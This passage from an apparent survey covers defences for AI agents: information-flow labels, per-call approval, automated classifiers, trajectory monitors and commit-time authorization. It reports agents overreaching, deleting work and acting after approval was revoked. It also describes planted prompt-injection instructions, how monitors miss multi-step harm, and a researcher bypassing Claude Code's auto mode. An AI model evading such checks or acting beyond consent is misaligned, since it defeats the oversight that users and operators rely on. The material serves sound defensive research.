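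The perfect security result is also partly due to the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted whenever at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no list of future attacks, so it would have to guess which sources to distrust. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that Fides had become part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's documentation describes Fides as an experimental feature.

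### Why the restrictions build up

When an agent combines data, the label on the result can only lose readers, and its trust status can only change from trusted to untrusted. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that, as a result, if a label blocks a message, the agent cannot unblock it by reading more. An agent that opens an untrusted web page in the morning may be unable to update the company's database all afternoon.

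In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied this *label creep* in a simulator. They divided tasks of 20 tool calls among several agents and counted the calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Labels spread partly because agents that could not communicate directly needed another agent to relay the data, and that agent picked up the data's label. With four sensitive calls per task, routing everything through a central agent raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points over the best possible arrangement.

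Adding direct connections and giving the sensitive tools to a few specialized agents each reduced the spread. But more connections mean more channels to monitor, and even the best arrangement left many calls affected. The simulator contained no language models, and a gate would not necessarily refuse every affected call, so these figures are useful for comparing designs but are a poor guide to how much work a real company would lose.

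Some researchers want to make the labels more precise. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes labels that estimate how much sensitive information an output carries, instead of a plain yes or no. Costa and colleagues point to work that tries to identify which messages influenced a model's answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. Both approaches would reduce false alarms, but a wrong estimate could let a secret through.

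APPA keeps the strict labels but gives the agent ways to continue. After a refusal, the agent can ask a person or a trusted program to approve that exact call, or have trusted software remove the sensitive parts of the data. It can also avoid a refusal by reading untrusted material in a temporary branch of the conversation. The branch returns only a value in a form fixed beforehand, such as a number or a choice from a list, and the system discards the rest. An attacker can still make the branch return a false value, so someone has to decide which values are safe to believe.

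On 20 corporate scenarios that Kravchenko and colleagues wrote themselves, agents using APPA completed between 87% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the prompt, and no attack succeeded. One model completed 35.0% of tasks when the researchers removed APPA's suggested remedies, and 56.5% when they removed its temporary branches. Two configurations of Fides completed 36% to 46% of tasks and let through 26% to 35% of attacks. But the researchers configured Fides themselves, and its policies lacked several rules that the scenarios tested, such as those on exact recipients and the order of steps. The experiments that removed parts of APPA are therefore better evidence for the value of recovery than the comparison with Fides.

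### Matching copied text and tracing files

AGATE stores fingerprints of 12-character stretches of text that the agent has read, along with the source of each. When a later call would send data across a protected boundary, AGATE compares the outgoing fields with the stored fingerprints.

Its designers give the example of a maintenance document that tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a public internet record. The value is actually a server credential. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine, but finding the same value in both would reveal the leak.

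However, copied text is a poor guide to whether a transfer is wrong. Six of 11 legitimate file-processing scenarios triggered at least one refusal, for a total of eight. Five refusals came from ordinary reuse of a file's contents, two from confusion over file names, and one from a transfer that did match the configured rule. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues did not measure how many of these tasks failed. Another four false refusals occurred because the agent had repeated text it had just read when filling in fields that only describe a command. The researchers removed these refusals by ignoring those fields.

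The matching can also miss a violation. In a simulated mailbox task, AGATE refused a call, the agent changed the inputs, and a later request for permanent deletion got through. Models often reword text, so this can happen without an attempt to deceive. Fides's labels would still apply after rewording because they do not depend on the words, but they also restrict harmless text that the model wrote after reading something sensitive.

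Hossain and colleagues trace files instead of phrases. Their monitor records each operation outside the model and treats a new file as derived from everything that went into it. They tested it at 80 points where a violation became visible only through earlier steps, and removed one component at a time to see which mattered. They counted false alerts on 120 separate legitimate cases:

| Monitor | Violations found, of 80 | False alerts, of 120 |
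|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 5 |
| Without the links between files | 48 | 6 |
| Without the user's policy | 30 | 15 |
| Without the record of earlier steps | 16 | 3 |

The last row is the closest to a local check, and it missed four violations in five. When the complete monitor was used as a gate, the number of attacked runs with an unauthorized effect, out of 120, fell from 52 to 6 for one small model and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The result depends on a full record of events, though. When the researchers hid some events, the monitor found only 51 of the 80 violations, and refusing every uncertain case reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%.

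All of these systems track data that the agent moves from one place to another. Costa and colleagues state that Fides does not prevent *implicit flows*, in which a secret influences what the agent does without appearing in what it sends. Suppose an assistant reads a confidential plan and emails the stationer only if the plan mentions closing the office. Even if the email says only "please call us", the stationer could learn about the closure from receiving it. To prevent this with labels alone, a gate would have to forbid nearly every visible action after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues judged too restrictive to be useful.

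### A secret revealed by a choice

Pandey and colleagues' main example is a scheduling assistant. A user asks it to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when the user is free or busy. The user does not authorize it to let the reasons for busy times affect what it discloses, although the assistant can read those reasons in the calendar. Consider two possible runs:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
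| Free times | Slots 10 and 11 | Slots 10 and 11 |
| Reason another slot is busy | An ordinary meeting | A confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

In both runs, the assistant offers a time when the user is free and doesn't mention the interview. The only difference in what the assistant knew was the reason for the busy slot. If that reason changed the offer, a colleague who has learned the assistant's habits could infer the interview from an offer of slot 11.

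In computer science, a *safety property* is a rule that some bad thing never happens during a run. A run that breaks the rule does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can repair it. The manager's $1,000 limit is a safety property, and the third $400 payment would break it. "The caterer eventually hears when it will be paid" is not a safety property, because the assistant could always still send the email later, but adding a deadline makes it one. Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that watches one run and can only halt it can enforce only safety properties.

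Michael Clarkson and Schneider coined the term *hyperproperty* in 2008 for a rule about a set of runs. "The assistant replies within a second on average" is an example, because a single reply can't show whether the rule holds. The scheduling rule is also a hyperproperty, because it concerns what the assistant would have offered if the hidden reason had been different.

### The purpose condition and its proof

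Pandey and colleagues write the rule as a condition on S, the set of runs that the agent can produce. For any two runs t and t′ in S,

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low(t) is the stated purpose and any other inputs that are not sensitive, while hi(t) is the sensitive context, in this case the full calendar. The function D selects the part of that context the purpose allows the agent to use, which is whether each slot is free. The agent discloses obs(t), and α keeps only the features of it that matter to the policy, such as the slot and the recipient. Under the condition, two runs that agree on everything the agent may use must also agree on what it discloses, and runs A and B together violate this.

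Their central theorem is that a monitor that examines one run at a time, and never raises a false alarm about this condition, detects no violations of it. If S contains only one run, the condition compares that run with itself. A run always discloses the same thing as itself, so every run complies on its own. A monitor with no false alarms cannot flag a compliant run, so it cannot flag any run.

The proof applies to any single-run monitor, regardless of how sophisticated it is or how much of the run it records. If such a monitor catches some of these violations, it must therefore also flag runs that comply.

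The theorem depends on a strict meaning of "false alarm". Suppose the assistant wrote in its working notes, "avoid slot 10 because of the interview". Most people would call an alarm justified, but under the definition it would be false, because the run still matches itself. A company could add a separate rule against using the interview as a reason, and a monitor could enforce that rule within one run whenever the notes revealed that reason. The theorem rules out a perfect detector for the condition, but not a useful, imperfect one.

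Randomness makes leaks harder to detect. One assistant might choose between free slots at random while another uses the secret reason, and both might offer slot 11 on a given day. A monitor with access to only the permitted information and the offer cannot distinguish them. When two runs are compared, a harmless random choice can also look like a leak. Many paired runs can provide statistical evidence, but no finite number is conclusive for every possible agent.

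### How much escapes a single-run monitor

The theorem covers only one of the eight kinds of failure that Pandey and colleagues identify. The others include actions outside the user's intent, data from forbidden sources, disclosures beyond the user's consent, and the use of delegated authority without renewed checks. They wrote AL-Synth, a program that searches small formal models of a workflow for the shortest violation in which every step is permitted. They then tested monitors with progressively more information about the run. A monitor with no such information missed all eight kinds of failure. One with the fullest record of a single run caught seven, although it could catch forbidden data flows only by accepting some false alarms. So a gate that keeps a fuller record of the run can catch most failures of composition, and only the purpose condition requires comparing runs.

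Pandey and colleagues also assessed six existing safeguards from their published designs. They interpreted what each design could do generously and did not run the software. They credited approval of each tool call with none of the eight kinds, CaMeL with five, and Fides with seven. None of the six compares one run with another. The researchers did reproduce the calendar example in LangGraph, where a guard that combined several checks on each action allowed all three steps in both runs.

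Nine language models then judged the steps in ten versions of the calendar scenario, each repeated three times, for 30 trials per model. When they saw the steps one at a time, eight models never blocked any. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in three trials, but it also blocked one in a trial of a harmless version, so its three blocks look like general caution. All nine models blocked an obviously improper email in 30 of 30 trials, so they were not simply permissive.

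When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the pair in all 30 trials. Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in only 17, so a model can still miss a violation when it has the information needed to detect it. The published counts for this test cover only violating pairs, so we can't tell from them how often the models would have flagged innocent ones. The ten versions also share one simple plot, so the test demonstrates the theorem clearly but is weak evidence of how a reviewer would perform on a busy company's records.

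Pandey and colleagues tested whether agents leak secrets in this way. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 80 scheduling episodes, changing only the hidden reason, and found no violations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. The same model showed no violations in ten tests of intent and ten of consent, but samples that small are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. An early analysis of the scheduling runs had reported a significant hidden signal. The raw answers showed that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions, and that the researchers' software had been counting a word whose use happened to differ. Anyone who compares runs has to decide which differences count, and a poor choice of α can lead to a false finding of a leak.

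### Designing the choice away

A company that cares about this kind of leak can accept false alarms, compare runs live or afterward, or give the agent fewer choices. If the policy requires the assistant to offer the earliest free slot and say nothing else, the permitted information determines the offer. By Pandey and colleagues' analysis, a single-run monitor can then handle the problem, because any other offer breaks a visible rule.

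Another option is to give the assistant a calendar that shows only free and busy times, without the reasons. The assistant then cannot reveal the interview, even through its choices, but it also can't see that Thursday's busy slot is an optional lunch the user would gladly move. Zhou and Zhang describe AirGapAgent, a system that similarly limits the private data an agent receives for a conversation.

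## What people and automated reviewers catch at each level

Software can enforce a spending limit or a label on a file without anyone's judgment, but a person or a model has to judge the many agent actions that no such rule covers. A unit of approval is useful only if that reviewer can tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. Several 2026 studies measured how often people and models get this right.

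### One dangerous command among many

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Its *auto mode* gives most of those decisions to a *classifier*, a language model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered the agent's permission requests as these came up. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Anthropic also had auto mode judge the same commands:

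| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. If a block from either had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone.

People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline is called *approval fatigue* because people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough harmless requests.

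People protecting their own work may catch more than 13.6%, since the testers had nothing to lose. The comparison also includes only catches, so a reviewer who refused every request would have scored 100%. False alarms were measured separately for auto mode, but Anthropic gives no such figure for the testers.

Records of real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. But users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

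### Requests, plans and plain descriptions

Claude Code users reject 3% of single permission requests. When the agent presents a plan for approval, they reject 39%.

The figures show that people engage with plans and often change them, but not that they review plans about thirteen times as carefully as single requests. Most single requests are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. And a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy, incomplete or not what they had in mind, without having noticed any danger. Testing whether people also notice a dangerous step would require planting one in a plan, as the tester study planted a command in a request.

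By June 2026, 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Any evaluation of per-call approval has to include these users, for whom it often provides no review.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about how they supervise the agents. It found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

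Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference well within chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve actions this way (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). Because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests, the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the gap remained.

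The most common reasons developers gave for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. The first three reasons are judgments about the task or about how the result compares with it. Developers who inspected *diffs*, line-by-line displays of what changed in the code, were also less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. These answers are self-reported and the sample was not representative, but they fit the idea that people supervise an agent's work more readily than its individual calls.

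People can do considerably better on single actions when the requests describe consequences in everyday language. In Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Yan compared three arrangements:

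| Who decides | Overreaching actions blocked | Requests per person |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model, which refers doubtful actions to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Standing rules the person wrote beforehand | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The first figure is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so they had little time to get tired and many chances to notice overreach. They may also have wanted some of the extra actions. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few would regard as a failure of supervision.

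In the second arrangement, the model had referred all seven overreaching actions to the person, so each one that went ahead did so with a person's approval. Even with a good filter, the cases that matter still depend on the human reviewer's judgment. The standing rules failed in a similar way. Participants could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as individual requests. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions described in those requests.

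### How auto mode judges a call

Auto mode allows some calls without review, including file reads and edits to files inside the project folder. Most others, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to the classifier.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for an action, and removes tool results because planted instructions arrive through them. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't tell where a value came from. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, it might have found the number in a search or made it up.

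The decision has two stages. First, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, it considers the same material again and reasons through it before giving a final answer. Anthropic tested both stages on ordinary calls from its own staff, on real overreaching actions and on artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Ordinary calls blocked (10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (52) | Data leaks missed (1,000) |
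|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is based on only 52 overreaching actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user might write "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier recognizes that this is destructive, but the request seems to cover it. The danger is often visible in the command, but the reviewer has to infer consent from loosely worded remarks earlier in the session and decide how far they extend. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix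 whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

When Anthropic tested the classifier with different inputs, it missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only the tool calls, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Auto mode therefore needs those remarks as evidence about the task, even though it decides one call at a time, so it is not a purely local check in the sense used here.

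Relying on the user's words offers little protection to someone who pastes in instructions without reading them. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much unnecessary access various defenses leave open, gave the agent instructions to make particular calls. It reports that auto mode allowed every call when the instructions came from the user, which is reasonable if the user meant them. Anthropic designed the auto mode classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even at the user's request.

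### What outsiders found

Anthropic designed these tests and sells the product. It also made auto mode the default on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests don't make people safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation.

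The first independent evaluation was much less favorable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the extent of the change or the risk was not. According to BestHub's summary of the paper, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed (19.8%).

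Auto mode missed 11% of plainly dangerous commands, 17% of real overreaching actions and 81% of actions that followed deliberately ambiguous requests. These tests used different versions and methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the miss rate was higher in tests where the user's wishes mattered more, as one would expect if judging consent is the hard part.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so auto mode's classifier had very little left to catch, and the result is weak evidence of how well it works. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a security researcher later got past auto mode in most of a handful of runs.

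The same test included Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Auto-review made a much larger visible difference than auto mode did, but Codex was still easier to attack. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Auto-review also uses a different trigger. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the agent works inside a sandbox, and a separate reviewer agent steps in only when the first agent asks to do something outside it. OpenAI says the reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. It gets far fewer requests than a reviewer of every command, which should reduce cost and false alarms. But it does not examine what happens inside the sandbox, so an agent that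 may write to the project folder can delete the user's work there without asking anyone.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose not to compare Codex with other reviewers because most of the harms in their tests would never have reached Codex. They tested auto mode's rules and two-stage process, using an OpenAI model as the classifier and the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. On 682 tasks in which a normal request could lead to harm, 14.8% ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the same agent ran without approval in a simpler program. The substitute classifier may explain part of this weak result.

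Their second set of tasks hid the harm inside a program that the command started, so the command looked the same in the dangerous and safe versions. Under auto mode's process, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. When the researchers gave their own reviewer the full conversation but no information about effects, it blocked 61.8% of the safe versions. When the same model was given a report of what each command had done in a trial run, it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the safe ones.

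### Harm that no single step shows

The tester study used one plainly dangerous command per session, so it provides no evidence about harm spread over several steps. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) lists such harm as a separate type of failure. In its example, an agent reads sensitive data, sends it out and then erases the traces, and each call looks harmless by itself.

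A simple calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose that a harmful run has 20 steps, that every step looks harmless, and that a reviewer blocks 0.4% of harmless-looking steps, which is auto mode's rate on ordinary calls. If the decisions are independent, the chance that the reviewer blocks at least one step is

1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰ ≈ 7.7%.

A reviewer that looks at each step separately and sees nothing unusual would stop about one in 13 harmful 20-step runs, and only by accident. It would stop innocent 20-step runs equally often, so a block would not indicate that anything was wrong. This is not an estimate of how well auto mode's classifier performs, because the classifier also reads the earlier calls and real decisions are unlikely to be independent. Most of the models that Pandey and colleagues showed one step at a time found nothing unusual.

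*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a reviewer can do better by considering the steps together. It contains 1,000 written accounts of work in five areas, including academic admissions, contracts and cybersecurity. The accounts come in pairs that share a task, one honest and one with a hidden unethical aim. In the admissions example, someone publishes criteria, adjusts the scoring and discusses how applicants fit with faculty members. Each step is defensible, but together they prepare a decision in favor of chosen candidates. The reviewer sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict how the account ends.

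The score is F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged accounts that really are unethical, with recall R, the share of unethical accounts that the reviewer flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Half the accounts are unethical, so a reviewer that flags every account without judging it has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67.

| Reviewer | Sees the first 40% of the harmless-looking steps | Sees all of them |
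|---|---|---|
| People | Not reported | 0.91 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | Not reported | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.61 |

The task was easy with hindsight. When the accounts included the openly unethical steps, the four general-purpose models tested recognized at least 92.5% of them in every area. Early warning was very difficult for most models, though GPT-4o, oddly, did better with less information. People did better than the models, but the researchers had removed annotators who scored below 0.3, which inflates the human result.

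The models that reasoned before answering usually did worse. Qwen3-30B, for example, fell from 0.80 to 0.59. Their written reasoning often judged each step acceptable without assessing the steps' combined effect, or accepted a step because it followed a formal procedure. A reviewer can therefore have the whole history and still, in effect, check each step separately.

These scores also come from a test in which half the cases were bad. Suppose that 8 runs in 100 would end in harm, and that a reviewer catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will raise about seven correct alarms and nine false ones. *PreAct-Bench* recalculated its results at that 8% rate. Gemma3-27B missed 14% of the unethical accounts, but 35% of its alarms would be correct. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms and missed 31% of the unethical accounts. No model both missed at most a quarter of them and was right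 in at least 70% of its alarms. The accounts are also short and written by a model, so real runs could be easier or harder to judge.

### Early warning or full context

A reviewer that acts too early stops honest work, and one that waits for certainty may be too late. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, describe this trade-off with three moments in a harmful run:

s ≤ b ≤ h

The first sign of risk appears at step s, the agent breaks the rules at step b, and step h is the last one at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. Suppose the invoice assistant reads a note asking it to change a supplier's bank account (s), changes it without permission (b) and later sends a payment to the new account (h). A reviewer has no grounds to intervene before s, and after h it is too late to stop the payment.

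Gu and colleagues trained a model called StepSafe to choose before each step whether to continue, ask the user or stop. Its training rewards it for continuing before s, asking between s and b, and stopping from b onward. They then compared it with other monitors on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks:

| Monitor | Built to judge | Harmful runs not stopped in time | Safe runs never interrupted |
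|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | Whole runs | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| AgentDoG | Whole runs | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| StepGuard | Single steps, with history | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| StepSafe, smaller version | Single steps, with history | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepSafe, larger version | Single steps, with history | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General use | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General use | 18.0% | 82.5% |

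The monitors built for whole runs missed very little harm, but mainly because they flagged most runs, including about six in ten safe ones, which is too many for any company to use them as a gate. The monitors built for steps were more selective, and the two general models did even better without special training. Because the step-level monitors also read the earlier part of the run, these results favor deciding at each step with the history available, but they don't show that judging a call in isolation is enough.

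The smaller StepSafe was also better than its base model at telling harmful runs from safe ones. Gu and colleagues matched 327 harmful runs with safe runs of the same task. StepSafe classified both runs correctly in 75.5% of the pairs. The base model did so in 36.4% and flagged both runs in 55.0%. Training made the model respond less to the subject of a task and more to what the agent did.

A reviewer has the most evidence after the run is over. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes a small model that reads the complete record of a run, decides whether planted instructions took control of the agent, and marks the steps they affected. The model scored an F1 of 0.983 on a benchmark of synthetic runs and found the exact point of entry in 98.7% of the attacked ones. It did worst on runs in which the agent obeyed the instructions only after some normal steps, but it still caught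 93.2% of these, while a simpler detector that relied on surface features caught 17.1%.

That score probably overstates how well it would work elsewhere. The same source generated all the runs, and a simple lookup that exploited a regularity in the invented users and contacts could classify 86% of them correctly. Seeing a complete run helps, but it does not make a general-purpose reviewer reliable. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite benchmarks of complete runs on which even leading models reached an F1 of only 76.7%.

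DriftNet gives its verdict after the run has finished, so it cannot block anything. This may be soon enough for an edited file, since someone can restore the old version, but it is too late for an email or a payment. For those, the company has to either rely on a judgment made with partial evidence or hold the effect back until a reviewer has seen more of the run.

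## Whether an effect can be known and fixed before it happens

Delaying an effect for review is useful only if the reviewer can find out what the effect will be and the system then commits exactly that effect. This is hard because a tool call often refers to things that can change before it runs.

### The same call with a larger effect

Suppose the accounting system has a tool that pays every invoice marked as approved. When the assistant proposes the call, the list contains invoices from the stationer, the cleaning firm and the caterer, totaling $910, and the manager says yes. Before the call runs, a bookkeeper approves a fourth invoice, for $60 from a printer. The same call now pays four suppliers a total of $970. Each payment is below $500 and the total is below $1,000, so even a gate with a running counter would allow it.

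This is stale consent, and lists that grow are only one cause of it:

| What the call relies on | Approved call | What can change before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| A query | Pay all approved invoices | A fourth invoice joins the list |
| An alias | Email the "suppliers" group | Someone adds an address to the group |
| A default value | Pay the caterer $180, with no paying account named | The company changes its default account |
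| A pointer | Send the caterer the latest contract | A newer draft becomes the latest |

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes a program called EffectGuard to prevent this. EffectGuard first does a *dry run*, which works out what a call would change without changing it. In the example, the dry run would produce three payments, each with a recipient and an amount, and the manager would approve that list instead of the call. Immediately before execution, EffectGuard works out the effect again and lets the call proceed only if

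effect now ⊆ effect approved.

The fourth invoice fails this test. If the caterer had withdrawn its invoice instead, the two remaining payments would pass, because the manager had approved both. The rule works well when people approve a list of independent items, but less well for changes that belong together. Moving a file means copying it and deleting the original, and the rule would allow the deletion without the copy, because the deletion alone is a subset of what the user approved.

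The researchers tested 1,377 valid proposals from real models in four simulated settings. When approval covered a tool, a session or a call's inputs, 7.8% of the proposals caused an unsafe effect broader than the one approved. EffectGuard allowed none of these effects and blocked no harmless calls. Tying approval to a snapshot of the state also prevented every unsafe effect, but it blocked calls whose effects had not grown.

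A simpler option is to replace names with what they refer to, such as actual email addresses, and have the user approve those. This was possible in only 49.0% of cases, and it still let through unsafe effects that came from pointers and default values. The 7.8% depends on how often the test settings changed at the wrong moment, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary offices. The comparison between tool designs is more useful to a developer. Tools that accept queries or aliases gave far more opportunities for stale consent than tools that require exact targets, such as a payment tool that takes three invoice numbers and therefore cannot pay a fourth invoice.

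### What to check before the write

A recheck has to separate changes that matter from those that don't. Correcting a spelling mistake on the caterer's invoice changes the record but leaves the payment as safe as before. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared three checks on 16 computer-administration tasks, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. For each task, they introduced some changes that made the action unsafe and others that did not.

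| Condition for going ahead | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% |
| This record has not changed | 80% |
| The facts that make the action safe still hold | 0% |

None of these checks allowed an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers specified. The third looks clearly best, but it relies on someone listing the relevant facts, and it missed all five additional hazards that the list did not cover. A company might use a cruder check and accept more false alarms where it does not trust its list.

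The check and the write also have to happen in one indivisible step, as with a shared spending counter. When the researchers forced another change between a separate check and write, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. The software also shouldn't rely on the model to track which version of a record it read. Some models supplied the wrong version number, and when that number matched the changed record, the unsafe write went through. This happened in 4.9% of decisions in one test. The error disappeared when the software recorded the version itself.

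Some designs tie an approval to a hash of the call's inputs. *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026), an individual proposal rather than an adopted internet standard, requires this so that approval for a refund of 12.00 cannot authorize one of 1,200.00. The hash shows whether the inputs have changed, but not whether the data behind them has, so "pay all approved invoices" has the same hash after more invoices are approved. *LEANGUARD* (2026) therefore ties each confirmation to both the exact proposal and the current revision of the data it depends on, and lets each confirmation be used only once.

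### Evidence that belongs together

Even if the effect is exactly the one the user approved, the approval itself may have lapsed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* calls its check at the commit point *commit-time authorization*. It uses five kinds of evidence, which might look like this for the cleaning firm's payment:

| Evidence | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Permission for this exact effect is still in force | The manager's approval of the $310 payment |
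| Premise | The facts behind the permission still hold | The invoice is still open |
| Dependency | Earlier steps have finished | Someone has checked the bank details |
| Binding | The request matches the permitted effect | The same recipient, account and amount |
| Eligibility | The chosen route is still allowed | Nobody has canceled this run |

A grant and a binding are always necessary, and the policy decides whether the other three apply. The rule against combining parts of different justifications is easy to break when the evidence comes from different systems and a gate checks each item separately. In the paper's example, someone gives approval 3 when a support ticket is at version 7. The ticket then changes to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it.

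| | Still in force? | Given for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

A gate that asks whether any approval is in force gets a yes, from approval 3. If it then asks whether any approval names the current version, it gets another yes, from approval 4. Both answers are true, yet nobody's current approval covers the ticket as it now stands. If J is a justification and k is a required item of evidence, the two tests are

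∃J ∀k valid(J, k) and ∀k ∃J valid(J, k).

Commit-time authorization uses the left-hand test, while the right-hand test accepts a mixture of evidence from different justifications. To prevent this, each system signs its evidence together with an identifier for the justification it belongs to. This error has appeared only in cases the researcher constructed, so there is no evidence yet of how often it happens in practice.

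The paper examines 17 security advisories for simpler mismatches, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, nothing changed after the approval, but the product did something the approval had not covered. For example, the agent could run a command in a different directory from the one the user had approved, or the approval dialog left out some of the command's inputs. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a relevant change, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. Rechecking for changes would have missed most of these failures, so the gate also has to compare what will run with what the person saw and approved. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common such failures are across products.

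### Revoking an approval during a task

An agent that notices a revoked approval could simply stop. To test whether agents do, the same researcher gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each run, the approval's owner withdrew it or one of the supporting facts changed. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and others had a tool for checking the current status. The table counts runs in which the agent completed the task without authorization when no gate stopped it:

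| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
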